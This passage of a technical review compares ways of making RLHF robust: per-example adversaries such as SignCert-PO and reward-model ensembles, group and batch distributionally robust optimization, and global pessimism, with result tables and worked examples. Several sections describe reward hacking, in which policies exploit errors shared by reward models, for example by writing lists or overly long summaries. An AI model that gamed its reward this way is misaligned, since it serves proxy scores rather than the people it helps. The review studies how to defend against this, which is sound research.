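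### How well it works

The experiments used the gold-reward set-up, and the gold model compared the trained policy's answers with reference answers. The two tasks were TL;DR, which involves summarizing Reddit posts, and AlpacaFarm. The policies came from two families of open language models, Pythia and Qwen2.5.

Ono and colleagues compared SignCert-PO with ordinary reinforcement learning and three other defences. The ensemble method averages the scores of three reward models and subtracts a penalty for disagreement. BSPO keeps the policy close to the kinds of answer that the reward model's data covers. AdvPO, from *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024), uses a shared adversary. The table gives the percentage of answers that the gold model rated above the reference.

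| Task and policy | Before RL | Ordinary RL | Ensemble | BSPO | AdvPO | SignCert-PO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TL;DR, Pythia 1B | 15.7 | 21.0 | 6.1 | 40.4 | 47.0 | 60.0 |
| TL;DR, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 27.3 | 66.9 | 59.6 | 78.3 | 58.1 | 66.0 |
| TL;DR, Pythia 2.8B | 25.2 | 63.6 | 38.1 | 50.0 | 69.1 | 72.0 |
| TL;DR, Qwen2.5 3B | 35.6 | 89.9 | 81.8 | 63.1 | 90.0 | 91.2 |
| AlpacaFarm, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 37.8 | 26.9 | 38.3 | 31.3 | 36.0 | 48.6 |
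| AlpacaFarm, Qwen2.5 3B | 47.9 | 42.3 | 46.9 | 43.8 | 48.6 | 50.8 |

SignCert-PO comes first in five of the six settings, but it leads by a large margin in only two, TL;DR with Pythia 1B and AlpacaFarm with the smaller Qwen model. On TL;DR with Qwen2.5 1.5B, it trails BSPO by 12 points and does no better than ordinary training. With Qwen2.5 3B on the same task, its lead over ordinary training is smaller than the variation between runs. Ono and colleagues suggest that the method helps most when the reward model is small, because small reward models become inaccurate faster as the policy changes.

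Much of SignCert-PO's 39-point lead with Pythia 1B comes from a late collapse in ordinary training, which peaked at 55.8 percent and then fell to 21.0. SignCert-PO peaked at 62.1 and finished at 60.0. Stopping ordinary training at its peak would have closed most of the gap, but a developer without a gold model wouldn't know when to stop. Ono and colleagues also tuned every method, including their own, by its gold win rate on the evaluation prompts, which no real developer could do. SignCert-PO still needed a KL penalty, since the gold reward collapsed with or without SignCert-PO when β was 0.001.

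Setting the quantile too high can make the method over-conservative. With Pythia 1B, raising it from 0.1 to 0.4 lifted the win rate from 20.3 to 60.0 percent, but at 0.5 the win rate fell to 53.4. With Qwen2.5 1.5B, every increase lowered the win rate, from 66.0 percent at 0.1 to 53.6 at 0.5. Over the same range, the reward model's accuracy on the policy's own answers rose from 67.1 to 71.7 percent. Restricting the policy to answers that the reward model judges accurately can therefore keep it from reaching better ones.

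More preference data did not always make SignCert-PO safe to use. When the Pythia 1B reward model was trained on 2.3 million preference pairs, ordinary training reached 64.1 percent and the best SignCert-PO setting reached 56.1. Ono and colleagues attribute the poor results at this size to overfitting in the reward model, but a developer would hope that a cautious method helps when the reward model is overfitted. These were single runs, and with half as much data SignCert-PO reached 77.9 percent while ordinary training reached 55.3.

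In one ablation, Ono and colleagues replaced the radius with one that depends only on the size of the advantage and ignores feature distance. This version scored 54.3 percent with Pythia 1B, achieving 33 of the 39 points that the full method gains over ordinary training. They also found that the advantage varied strongly between answers with high and low weights, while the feature distance varied little. Most of the benefit therefore comes from discounting answers that score close to the group average. This supports treating answers differently, but it is weaker evidence that the method finds unusual answers that the reward model scores incorrectly.

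Other checks also support the method. With Gemma-3-27B, an unrelated model, as the judge, SignCert-PO won 43.7 percent of comparisons with Pythia 1B, against 25.1 for AdvPO and 13.3 for ordinary training. Groups of 4 and 16 answers gave similar results to groups of 8. Although the formula covers changes only to the final layer, the radius had a rank correlation of 0.72 with how often a sign survived random changes to the whole reward model. The method adds negligible computation because the reward model already produces the features when it scores an answer.

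### A separate error for each comparison

In *Oracle-Robust Online Alignment for Large Language Models*, Li, Gaur and Aggarwal (2026) let the adversary change the preferences. During training, the policy writes pairs of answers, and a preference oracle, such as a pool of annotators or an AI judge, picks the better answer in each pair. If the oracle prefers the first answer with probability p, the adversary may replace p with any value within ρ of it, separately for every prompt and pair. The allowed oracles form a product set, so the worst one combines the worst choices for each pair.

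To calculate the damage, let h now be the amount by which training has raised the log-probability of the first answer, minus the same amount for the second. The training loss is −log σ(βh) if the oracle prefers the first answer and −log σ(−βh) if it prefers the second. The two losses differ by β|h|, so moving p by ρ in the harmful direction adds ρβ|h|. The robust loss is therefore exactly

ordinary loss + ρβ × average of |h|.

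The penalty is zero when the policy matches the reference model and grows as the policy changes the relative odds of its answers. When trained on a single pair, a policy that starts at the reference moves only if the oracle's preference is more than ρ away from 50 percent. With ρ at 0.075, a 55 percent preference has no effect, but a 70 percent preference does. As in the ablation by Ono and colleagues, the caution applies to pairs with preferences near 50 percent. But since ρ is the same for every pair, familiar and unfamiliar pairs with the same p are treated alike. A separate adversary for each example adds caution where the oracle is unreliable only if the size of the uncertainty set reflects that reliability.

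Li and colleagues tested the objective with a simple policy that chose among twelve fixed answers to each prompt. They biased the oracle by up to 7.5 percentage points toward a stylistic trait wherever that trait conflicted with the true reward.

| Training objective | Loss under true preferences | Loss under worst-case oracle | Average of \|h\| |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.6923 | 0.6960 | 0.4928 |
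| Robust | 0.6931 | 0.6932 | 0.0025 |
| Ordinary with a tuned KL penalty | 0.6930 | 0.6933 | 0.0385 |

The robust objective has the lowest worst-case loss because its policy has learned almost nothing from any oracle. A policy identical to the reference has a loss of log 2, or 0.6931, whatever the oracle prefers. A tuned KL penalty gives nearly the same result as the robust objective. Li and colleagues chose this radius by its performance under severe oracle error. Keeping the policy's true reward within 0.001 of the ordinary policy's would have required a radius one fortieth as large. They therefore say that the choice of radius depends on risk tolerance and that the objective does not determine it.

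### Errors that all the reward models share

The main objection to a per-example adversary is that it can only pick errors from its uncertainty set. If every reward function in the set makes the same mistake, the adversary offers no protection, however often it picks. Reward-model ensembles, an older form of per-example adversary, show this problem clearly.

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained five reward models on the same data with different random seeds and gave each answer the lowest of its five scores. The five models are the adversary's uncertainty set, and the adversary chooses one of them separately for each answer. This prevents over-optimization as long as at least one of the five does not overrate the answer.

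The first experiments used best-of-n sampling, in which the policy writes n answers and keeps the one with the highest score. Scoring each answer by the lowest of the five reward models' scores produced no over-optimization, even with n at 12,500 and a quarter of the preference labels deliberately wrong. Averaging the five scores did produce it. In reinforcement learning, using the lowest score reduced over-optimization, and adding a small KL penalty of 0.01 eliminated it. With a single reward model, the penalty had to be twenty times larger, and the final answers were worse.

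Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, reached a less favourable conclusion using human preference data. They pretrained five language models and fine-tuned each one five times as a reward model, so they could compare ensembles whose members were pretrained separately with ensembles whose members differed only in fine-tuning, like those of Coste and colleagues. With the largest reward models and best-of-n sampling on TL;DR, averaging over separately pretrained members gave a win rate of 90 percent over the starting policy's summaries, compared with 87.3 percent when members shared their pretraining and 85.3 percent for a single reward model. Taking the minimum did worse overall than the other ways of combining scores, although it did slightly better than averaging with smaller reward models on TL;DR.

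The minimum also has a technical weakness. Preferences determine only the differences between scores, so one reward model may score every answer to a prompt 10 points lower than the others do and still agree with them on every preference. That model would then supply the minimum for every answer, and the rest of the ensemble would have no effect. Eisenstein and colleagues had to add a term to the training loss to keep the models' scores on a common level. SignCert-PO avoids this problem because advantages are already differences.

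Diverse pretraining did not remove the shared errors. When Eisenstein and colleagues trained an assistant against an ensemble, it wrote about 50 percent of its answers as lists, compared with about 8 percent of both the preferred and the rejected answers in the preference data. Rewarding quality doubled the length of summaries, while rewarding factual consistency made them shorter and left out numbers. These runs used the ensemble's average score, but the minimum would have helped only where at least one member gave the answer a low score. Eisenstein and colleagues explain that ensembles tend to measure uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad answers but underestimate it far from the training data. Optimization moves the policy away from that data, to where all the members may extrapolate in the same wrong way.

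Newer work confirms the problem. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) describes training with several models as judges of solutions to grade-school math problems. Their combined reward was smoother than a single judge's, and accuracy improved at first, but with longer training the reward kept rising while true accuracy fell. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that ensembles reduce reward hacking under certain conditions, one of which is that the members' errors are unbiased. It warns that members fine-tuned from the same base model may have correlated errors, which combining the members cannot remove. In experiments by Ono and colleagues, Pythia 1B's win rate fell from 15.7 percent before reinforcement learning to 6.1 percent after training with the ensemble. Using larger reward models in the ensemble didn't help.

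Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, calculate how little extra judges can add. If J judges have errors of equal variance and average correlation ρ, the variance of their average error is

(1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J) × the variance of one judge's error.

With a correlation of 0.5, five judges reduce the variance to 60 percent of a single judge's, and no number of judges brings it below 50 percent. Searching over more answers makes the remaining error worse. For a policy that keeps the best-scoring of K answers, the bound on how far the ensemble overrates the chosen answer is a constant for the prompt plus a term proportional to the square root of log K. Going from 10 candidates to 1,000 raises that term by 73 percent.

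They also prove that no rule based only on the judges' scores can detect an error that all the judges share, whether the rule uses the scores' average, their minimum or the amount of disagreement. If every judge overrates lists by 2 points, the scores are exactly the same as they would be if lists really were 2 points better and every judge were right.

Defenders of separate adversaries can reply that an ensemble is only one way to build the uncertainty set. SignCert-PO perturbs a single reward model, so it doesn't depend on disagreement between models. On AlpacaFarm with Qwen2.5 1.5B, it won 48.6 percent of comparisons, while the ensemble won 38.3 percent. Its radius is also somewhat informative about real errors. In a test on TL;DR, the proxy's advantage signs agreed with the gold model's more often when the radius was large.

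But the formula for the radius limits this reply. Since A = w · d, dividing its size by ‖d‖ gives

Δ = ‖w‖ × |cos θ|,

where θ is the angle between the reward weights and the answer's difference from its group. The radius is largest when an answer differs from the others *only* in ways that the reward model values. If the model has wrongly learned to value lists, an answer that stands out mainly because it is a list can have a large radius and keep nearly its full weight. SignCert-PO can catch answers that earn their scores through features the reward model values only weakly, which is how the two bad answers in the toy experiment earned theirs. It cannot catch a mistake that the reward model has learned strongly, because the true reward appears nowhere in the formula.

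Detecting such a mistake requires information from outside the reward model. Afrin and Shihab show that comparing the judges with one stronger judge is not enough, because random errors by the stronger judge look exactly like an error that all the others share. A developer can separate the two effects by using two outside measures of quality whose errors are independent. They recommend measures that work in different ways, such as a program that checks answers exactly and a judge that was not used in training.

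## The case for an adversary over batches or groups

Training against a per-example adversary guards against a wrong reward for a single answer. But many failures after release happen because the mix of users or tasks changes. When a company launches an assistant in a new country, or a coding tool becomes popular with beginners, thousands of similar requests arrive together. An adversary can model such a shift by changing how much each example counts, while leaving the examples and their rewards unchanged.

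An overall average hides this risk. Suppose 95 percent of a model's users belong to a majority group, and the model answers 98 percent of that group's requests well but only 40 percent of everyone else's. Its average is 95 percent. If the minority grows to half of all users, the average drops to 69 percent, although neither the model nor the reward function has changed. A global adversary that can only pick a different reward function would miss the problem, because the reward function was already right. A per-example adversary would prepare the model for thousands of unrelated errors instead of poor service to one group.

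An adversary over batches is also more practical, because training already processes examples in batches. Finding the true worst case over the whole dataset would require computing the loss on every example before each step. Levy, Carmon and colleagues (2020) found in *Large-Scale Methods for Distributionally Robust Optimization* that using random batches took 9 to 36 times fewer gradient computations than using the full dataset. Most developers who want an adversary over the whole dataset will therefore end up using one over batches, so they need to know how the two differ.

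### Training for the worst group

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, studied group DRO, which minimizes

max over groups g of [ average loss on group g ].

The adversary may mix the groups in any proportions, but it always does best by putting all the weight on one group, since a weighted average of the groups' losses cannot exceed the highest of them. It cannot reweight examples within a group. Sagawa and colleagues chose this restriction because an adversary that can shift weight freely between examples may prepare the model for implausible distributions.

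Their experiments used datasets in which an irrelevant feature usually predicts the right label. In Waterbirds, most waterbirds appear in front of water, and only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land. In CelebA, the task is to recognize blond hair, and blond men are rare. In MultiNLI, the model judges whether one sentence contradicts another, and words such as "never" usually signal a contradiction. A model that relies on these shortcuts does well on average but badly on the groups where the shortcuts fail.

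The training algorithm keeps a weight for each group. At each step it does the following:

1. It draws an example and computes the loss.
2. It multiplies the weight of that example's group by exp(η × loss), where η is a small step size, and rescales all the weights to add up to 1.
3. It updates the model on the example, scaling the update by the group's new weight.

Suppose two groups start with equal weights and η is 0.1. One example with a loss of 2 raises its group's weight from 0.50 to 0.55. After ten such examples, with no losses in the other group, the weight is 0.88. A group's weight carries over from step to step, even when the current batch contains none of its members. Sagawa and colleagues found that an earlier algorithm, which picked the worst group at each step, was unstable.

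At first, group DRO hardly helped. Large neural networks can fit every training example, and when a model has no training loss, there is no worst group for the adversary to pick. On CelebA, ordinary training and group DRO both reached nearly perfect training accuracy in every group and 41.1 percent test accuracy on the worst group. Sagawa and colleagues then used a much stronger penalty on large weights, which kept the models from fitting the training data perfectly. With this penalty, worst-group test accuracy was 86.7 percent for group DRO and 37.8 percent for ordinary training. A group adversary would likewise hardly help a reward model that fits all its training comparisons.

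The next table gives test accuracy in percent after they tuned each method. "Fixed weights" means sampling every group equally often.

| Dataset | Worst group, ordinary | Worst group, fixed weights | Worst group, group DRO | Average, ordinary | Average, group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 63.7 | 88.0 | 91.4 | 97.0 | 93.5 |
| CelebA | 47.8 | 83.3 | 88.9 | 94.9 | 92.9 |
| MultiNLI | 66.4 | 64.8 | 77.7 | 82.8 | 81.4 |

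Group DRO lowers average accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 points and raises worst-group accuracy by 11 to 41 points. Fixed weights achieve most of this gain on the two image datasets, but they fail on MultiNLI, where the model fits the rare group very closely at the expense of the others. A small group isn't always a hard one, and an adversary that responds to losses can put more weight on the groups with high loss, whatever their size.

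### Groups of people with different preferences

*Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, by Ramesh, Hu and colleagues, applies the same idea to language models. The groups are populations or topics, and the loss is that of direct preference optimization (DPO) or a similar method. The adversary picks the group whose preferences the model fits worst. The method shares the abbreviation GRPO with Group Relative Policy Optimization, an unrelated reinforcement learning algorithm whose groups are sets of answers to one prompt.

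Ramesh and colleagues prove that an adversary over groups does not change the best policy if it acts only when the policy maximizes a learned reward. This is because the prompt states which group a request comes from, so the policy can answer each group differently and improve its answers for one without making them worse for another. They therefore apply the adversary to the loss on the preference data, which can stay high for a group with few or difficult comparisons.

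Their algorithm updates group weights much as Sagawa and colleagues' does, but it draws examples in proportion to group size and corrects for this by dividing each example's contribution by its group's share of the data. They tested it on survey questions answered by people in Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan. Of the 2,539 questions, 309 came from China and 712 from Japan, so the correction multiplies each Chinese example by 8.2 and each Japanese one by 3.6, before the group weights apply.

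Ramesh and colleagues compared the group-robust method with the ordinary version over five runs on Gemma-2B, a small open model, with countries as the groups. The robust method had a lower loss and higher accuracy on the worst group, and its losses were more even across countries. It put the most weight on the two countries where the model was least accurate before preference training. In simulations, it also performed better than fixed weights based on group size, most clearly when the groups differed in difficulty as well as size. They say that the method has no significant advantage when groups are balanced and equally hard, and that it can lower average performance. They also offer a version that balances performance on the worst group against average performance.

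The survey experiment measures whether the model ranks a country's most popular answer above a randomly chosen alternative. It tests how well the model fits known preferences for only five groups, and doesn't show that the model would serve those populations better in conversation.

### Batch size changes the objective

Without group labels, an adversary can instead reweight the examples in each batch. A common version can multiply any example's weight by up to 1/α. When α is 0.1, it puts all the weight on the tenth of the batch with the highest loss.

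Suppose a model has a loss of 1 on 10 percent of examples and 0 on the rest. Over the whole population, the worst tenth has an average loss of 1. In a batch of ten, the worst tenth is a single example, and its loss is 1 unless the batch contains no failures. The probability of a batch with no failures is 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35, so the worst-tenth loss averages about 0.65 across batches.

| Batch size | Average loss of the batch's worst tenth |
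|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 |
| 10 | 0.65 |
| 20 | 0.74 |
| 100 | 0.88 |
| 1,000 | 0.96 |
| Whole population | 1 |

These differences can change which model scores better. A rival model with a loss of 0.7 on every example scores 0.7 at any batch size. The first model scores better than the rival with batches of 10, but worse with batches of 20 and on the population as a whole.

Levy and colleagues prove that the average batch value never exceeds the population value. For this adversary, the gap is at most proportional to B/√(αn), where B is the largest possible loss and n the batch size. The reason lies in another way to write the worst-case loss:

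min over t of { t + average of max(loss − t, 0)/α }.

The threshold t separates the worst examples from the rest. For each batch, the formula uses the threshold that gives the lowest value on that batch's examples, so choosing a new threshold each time can only lower the average.

By contrast, the adversary that picks a reward function for each batch becomes milder as batches grow, as the earlier ordering showed. An adversary that reweights examples has no effect on a batch of one, because a single example always has all the weight. It becomes harsher as batches grow, because larger batches contain more failures to emphasize. "Batch adversary" can thus refer to two objectives that respond to batch size in opposite directions, so a developer who specifies one should also state what the adversary controls.

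In experiments with linear models on digits and ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, Levy and colleagues found the gap was negligible even with batches of 10. They also prove that it shrinks in proportion to 1/n when losses vary smoothly between examples. But the larger bound is tight for losses of 0 or 1. A model that is usually safe but occasionally causes serious harm has losses of nearly that kind, so its batch values could be much too optimistic.

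### Reweighting in language-model training

*Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Mandal, Sasnauskas and Radanović, 2025) lets an adversary reweight the examples in each batch at every stage of RLHF. An example is a comparison between two answers for the reward model and DPO, and a prompt with an answer from the current policy for reinforcement learning. The adversary may move a share ρ of the batch's weight from the examples with the lowest loss to the one with the highest. If ρ is 0.4 and the batch has 16 examples, the example with the highest loss gets 46 percent of the weight.

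Mandal and colleagues state that for any bounded loss, the gap between batch and population values shrinks roughly as √(log n/n). This can't be right for their adversary, which has no limit on the weight of a single example. Suppose one comparison in a million has a loss of 1 and the rest have a loss of 0. With ρ at 0.4, the population adversary puts 40 percent of the weight on those rare comparisons, for a loss of 0.4. A batch of 10,000 contains one only about 1 percent of the time, so the average batch value is about 0.004. The gap is therefore almost 0.4, but their bound would limit it to 0.2. The proof relies on an inequality between two norms that holds only in the other direction. When failures are rare, this batch objective can differ greatly from the population objective even with very large batches.

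The experiments used a two-billion-parameter Gemma model and 400,000 comparisons. On RewardBench, which tests whether reward models prefer the better of two answers, average accuracy rose from 71.8 percent with ordinary training to 74.7 percent with ρ at 0.4. Nearly all of the gain came from reasoning, where accuracy rose from 65.2 to 76.3 percent. Nearly all of the reasoning gain came from a single set of math problems, where accuracy rose from 47.7 to 71.1 percent. The six programming sets each changed by about 3 points or less.

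Other tests of the reward models gave mixed results. At the same setting, accuracy on a benchmark of helpful, honest and harmless answers fell from 83.3 to 81.0 percent. When Mandal and colleagues removed one source of comparisons from the training data, every robust reward model did worse than the ordinary one on MT-Bench, a test of conversation. Robust DPO's accuracy on the helpful, honest and harmless benchmark rose from 69.0 percent without an adversary to 70.8 percent with ρ at 0.8. It fell to 56.5 percent with ρ at 1, which lets the adversary put the whole batch's weight on one comparison.

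*Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (Xu, Vemuri et al., 2025) presents two robust forms of DPO that also need no group labels, KLDPO and WDPO. KLDPO weights each comparison in proportion to exp(loss/τ), and a smaller τ makes the adversary stronger. WDPO lets the adversary change the comparisons themselves within a shared budget. It approximates this by adding a penalty that grows with the loss's sensitivity to small changes in the examples.

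In one experiment, they trained GPT-2 on preferences that mostly rewarded expressions of fear, then evaluated it on preferences that increasingly rewarded anger. Ordinary DPO did best near the training mix and got much worse as the preferences shifted, while both robust versions stayed stable. They also trained Llama models on general preferences and tested them on a public leaderboard. The next table compares ordinary DPO with KLDPO at a τ of 0.005.

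| Test | 3B, ordinary | 3B, KLDPO | 8B, ordinary | 8B, KLDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions | 0.55 | 0.74 | 0.62 | 0.72 |
| Competition math | 0.08 | 0.19 | 0.03 | 0.24 |
| Multistep reasoning over stories | 0.36 | 0.35 | 0.44 | 0.34 |

The gains in the first two rows are large, but the 8B model loses 10 points on the third test. A τ of 0.005 is also extreme. Under the formula, a comparison gets about 485 million times the weight of one whose loss is 0.1 lower, so nearly all the weight can fall on the worst comparison. With a τ of 0.05, the ratio would be 7.4.

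*Online Distributionally Robust LLM Alignment via Regression to Relative Reward* (Sahu and Wells, 2026) shows that halving the error in the policy's parameters takes 4 times as much data for both KLDPO and WDPO, the same as for ordinary DPO. Xu and colleagues' guarantees, which rest on similar assumptions, had implied 16 times as much because of a weakness in the proof, so robust training seemed in theory to need much more data.

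*Distributionally Robust Token Optimization in RLHF* (Jin, Hu and Paschalidis, 2026) applies batch reweighting to reinforcement learning on math problems. Its adversary reweights whole answers and cannot single out tokens, though the policy still gets a separate reward for each token through an existing method, Reinforced Token Optimization. An answer's loss is roughly the negative of its average advantage, so the adversary gives more weight to answers that did worse than expected, and training concentrates on making them less likely. Unequal weights also avoid the cancellation that occurs when advantages within a group add up to zero.

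One version uses exponential weights like those in KLDPO. The other takes the average loss in the batch and adds √ρ times the standard deviation of the losses. With ρ at 0.1, an answer whose loss is two standard deviations above average gets 1.63 times the weight of an answer with average loss, a much milder reweighting than KLDPO applies at its smallest τ.

Jin and colleagues trained Llama3-8B on 10,000 math problems and tested it on others. The second version raised accuracy from 73.2 to 79.9 percent on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and from 60.8 to 65.6 percent on a German translation. Without the token-level rewards, the same adversary raised GSM8K accuracy only to 73.8 percent. When the training and test problems both came from GSM8K, the robust versions scored 79.8 and 80.1 percent, and the ordinary one scored 80.2. Training against distribution shifts should help most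 when a shift occurs, and these results fit that pattern. Most of the gain, however, depended on combining the adversary with token-level rewards.

### Why free reweighting may not be enough

An adversary that reweights individual examples may not change which classifier ranks best. Suppose each example counts as 1 if the classifier gets it wrong and 0 otherwise, and the adversary can multiply any example's weight by up to ten. A classifier with a 5 percent error rate then has a worst-case error rate of 50 percent, and one with a 6 percent error rate has a worst-case rate of 60 percent. As long as error rates stay below 10 percent, the classifier with the lowest ordinary error also has the lowest worst-case error. The first classifier therefore still ranks higher even if all of its errors fall on one minority and the second's are spread evenly. Weihua Hu and colleagues made this argument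 in 2018, in work that Sagawa and colleagues cite as an early version of group DRO.

The equivalence depends on counting errors, but training usually minimizes smooth losses, which also depend on the model's confidence. Reweighting can therefore change the result, as it did for Mandal and colleagues and for Xu and colleagues, but nothing directs the change toward the populations a developer cares about. Group structure directs it there by requiring the adversary to raise the weight of a whole population at once. If the minority in the example makes up 5 percent of users, the first classifier misclassifies all of them, and group DRO selects the second.

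Wrong labels are a more serious problem. Suppose a reward model has correctly learned that one answer is 2 points better than another. Its loss on the comparison is 0.13 if the annotator agreed and 2.13 if the annotator clicked the wrong button. Under exponential weights with a τ of 0.5, the wrong label gets about 55 times the weight of a correct one. If 5 percent of labels are wrong, they receive 74 percent of the total weight, and training pushes the model to unlearn the correct preference.

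Groups protect against labeling mistakes when the mistakes are spread evenly. If 5 percent of labels are wrong in every group, each group's average loss rises by 0.1, and the worst group stays the same. The protection fails when mistakes are concentrated in one group, for example because a company hired less careful annotators for one language. The adversary then gives that group more weight, as it would if the model served the group poorly, and this trains the model to fit the bad labels.

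### Groups that nobody has defined

Group DRO needs someone to define the groups and label the training data. It also tolerates failures that barely change a group's average. If a group of 10,000 programming requests includes 100 questions about insulin pumps and the model fails all 100, the group's failure rate rises by at most 1 percentage point. The adversary may never pick that group, even though those questions matter most.

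Finer groups would expose the failure but make the averages less reliable. Suppose there are 100 groups of 50 examples each, and the true failure rate is 10 percent in all of them. The worst group will show a failure rate of about 22 percent by chance, and the adversary will focus on that group. Small groups are also easier to memorize. On Waterbirds, even with a strong penalty, the gap between training and test accuracy was 15.4 points in the smallest group and 1.0 in the largest. To counter this, Sagawa and colleagues added C/√n to each group's loss, where n is the group's size and C is a constant they tuned. This raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6 to 90.5 percent and lowered average accuracy from 96.6 to 93.7 percent.

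Groups don't have to be exact. Experiments by Sagawa and colleagues suggest that group DRO can keep worst-group accuracy high even when the groups are imperfect. Developers can also find groups by clustering the examples or consulting experts, as Ramesh and colleagues suggest. Xu and colleagues describe an earlier method, MaxMin-RLHF, that assumes several hidden populations with different reward functions. It estimates them by expectation-maximization, which alternates between guessing which population each piece of feedback came from and refitting each population's reward function. The policy then maximizes the lowest of the resulting rewards. Learning groups from data can reveal divisions that nobody thought to label, but only if those divisions leave a pattern in the preferences, so a population that rarely gives feedback will still be missing.

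For wrong labels, Sahu and Wells point to R3M, a method that treats corrupted comparisons as rare outliers. It fits the reward model while allowing corrections to individual comparisons, with a penalty that keeps most corrections at zero. A comparison that strongly contradicts the rest then has less influence, whereas free reweighting gives it more. Both methods respond to high loss, which can come from a wrong label or from a user with rare preferences. A second label from an annotator in the same population could often distinguish the two, since a mistake is unlikely to happen twice but a shared preference should reappear.

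## The case for one adversary over the whole objective

Suppose a developer doesn't know whether users like formal answers, and the policy answers some prompts formally and others casually. A per-example adversary will choose rewards that penalize formality wherever the policy is formal and favor it wherever the policy is casual. A batch adversary can change its choice from one batch to the next, even though the users stay the same. Supporters of a global adversary object that no real population has such tastes. If one reward function describes what people want, the policy should guard against errors in that function. An error that hurts on some prompts will often help on others.

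### What a shared reward function rules out

Suppose again that an answer's reward is the dot product of its feature vector φ and a weight vector. The developer estimates the weights as ŵ and allows the true weights to be any w that satisfies

(w − ŵ)ᵀM(w − ŵ) ≤ b².

These weights form an ellipsoid around ŵ. The matrix M summarizes the training data and makes the ellipsoid narrow in directions where data are plentiful, while b sets its overall size. An adversary facing a single answer can lower its reward by at most b × U(φ), where

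U(φ) = √(φᵀM⁻¹φ).

Over many answers, the comparison works as it did for weight shifts of limited length, with U in place of length:

- **Per-example adversary:** b × average of U(φ)
- **Global adversary:** b × U(average of φ)

The global penalty is never larger than the per-example penalty, because the length of an average vector is at most the average of the lengths. Zhang, Ton and colleagues use this inequality in *Mitigating Reward Overoptimization via Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* to argue that a shared adversary is less pessimistic. In the extreme case, two answers have opposite feature vectors of length 1. If M is the identity matrix and b is 1, the per-example penalty is 1 and the global penalty is 0.

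In a less extreme case, we can suppose that the features are completeness and formality, and that M is diagonal with entries of 100 and 4 because the data contain much more information about completeness. The policy's answer to prompt A has features (1, 1), and its answer to prompt B has (1, −1). Each answer has an uncertainty of √(1/100 + 1/4), or 0.51, but their average, (1, 0), has an uncertainty of only 0.1. The global adversary gains nothing by changing the weight on formality, because an equal gain on the other prompt offsets any loss on one.

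The case for a global adversary depends on the claim that mistakes on different prompts have a common source. Having one true reward function isn't enough to produce this benefit, because a single function can favour formality in legal questions and penalize it in small talk. An uncertainty set that limits the error on each prompt separately allows such a function, and by the interchange rule the global adversary is then as harsh as a per-example one. The weights in a reward model's final layer are one common source of mistakes. Mistakes in the features themselves may differ from prompt to prompt, and the ellipsoid leaves them out.

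### Pessimism in offline reinforcement learning

Offline reinforcement learning trains a policy on a fixed log of past behaviour, without trying new actions. Its errors resemble those of a reward model trained on a fixed set of comparisons, and researchers in the field have developed both kinds of adversary.

Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, explain why taking logged data at face value is dangerous. Suppose a log contains 100 trials of an action whose true value is 1, and a single trial of each of 50 actions whose true value is 0. If the noise in each trial has a standard deviation of 1, the highest recorded value among the 50 will be about 2.25 on average, and a learner that picks the action with the highest estimate will usually choose one of them. Subtracting 3/√N from the estimate for an action with N trials fixes this by lowering the good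 action's estimate to about 0.7 and the lucky one's to about −0.75.

Their algorithm, pessimistic value iteration, applies such penalties to tasks with many steps. It works backward from the last step. For each state and action, it estimates the immediate reward plus the value of what follows, then subtracts a penalty that covers the likely error at that point. In the linear case, the penalty is a constant times U(φ). With high probability, the resulting policy falls short of the optimal one by at most twice the sum of the penalties along the optimal policy's path. The log therefore only has to cover what the optimal policy does.

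Together, these pointwise penalties can describe an environment that could not exist. A penalty of 0.5 per step lowers the estimated value by 5 over ten steps, even if no single environment that fits the log is that bad. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that the policy also avoids poorly covered states that may be valuable.

Xie, Cheng and colleagues (2021), in *Bellman-consistent Pessimism for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, apply the adversary to the policy as a whole. A value function predicts the total future reward from each state and action. For each candidate policy, they collect the value functions that fit the logged data, meaning that the value at each logged step roughly equals the reward plus the discounted value of the next step. The adversary picks the one that gives the policy the lowest value at the start of the task, and the learner chooses the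 policy whose lowest value is highest. In the proof for their practical algorithm, each value function the adversary picks corresponds to an environment with the true dynamics but a different reward function, so the adversary in effect picks one alternative reward function for everything the policy does.

Xie and colleagues guarantee that the chosen policy is nearly as good as any policy the log covers well, and not much worse than the policy that produced the log. When the value functions are rich enough to represent the problem, the error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n for n logged steps. In a linear problem with d features and few actions, their method needs about 1/d as many samples as Jin and colleagues' method. But their bound for this case still contains the average of U(φ), not the smaller U of the average φ, so it doesn't prove that errors cancel across states as they do between the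 two opposite vectors.

The whole-policy approach is also harder to compute, because the learner must evaluate every candidate policy against its own worst case. Xie and colleagues' practical version has a general error bound proportional to n^(−1/5), so halving the bound takes 32 times as much data, compared with 4 times at a rate of n^(−1/2). *Provable Benefits of Actor-Critic Methods for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) develops a related method for linear problems, in which a critic judges each policy in a single pessimistic environment. *OPRIDE* (2026), a recent paper on learning from preferences, builds on Xie and colleagues' algorithm.

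Banghua Zhu, Jiantao Jiao and Michael Jordan applied a global adversary to learning from human feedback in 2023, in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*. They fit linear reward weights to comparisons, form an ellipsoid around them, and choose the policy with the best average reward under the worst single weight vector in the ellipsoid. Their bound on the policy's shortfall is proportional to U of the optimal policy's average features, measured from a fixed reference vector. The cancellation appears in this bound, so the data need to cover the optimal policy only on average. They also show that a policy that maximizes the fitted reward can fail where the pessimistic one succeeds. The work is purely theoretical, as Zhang and colleagues note.

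### AdvPO's reference answers

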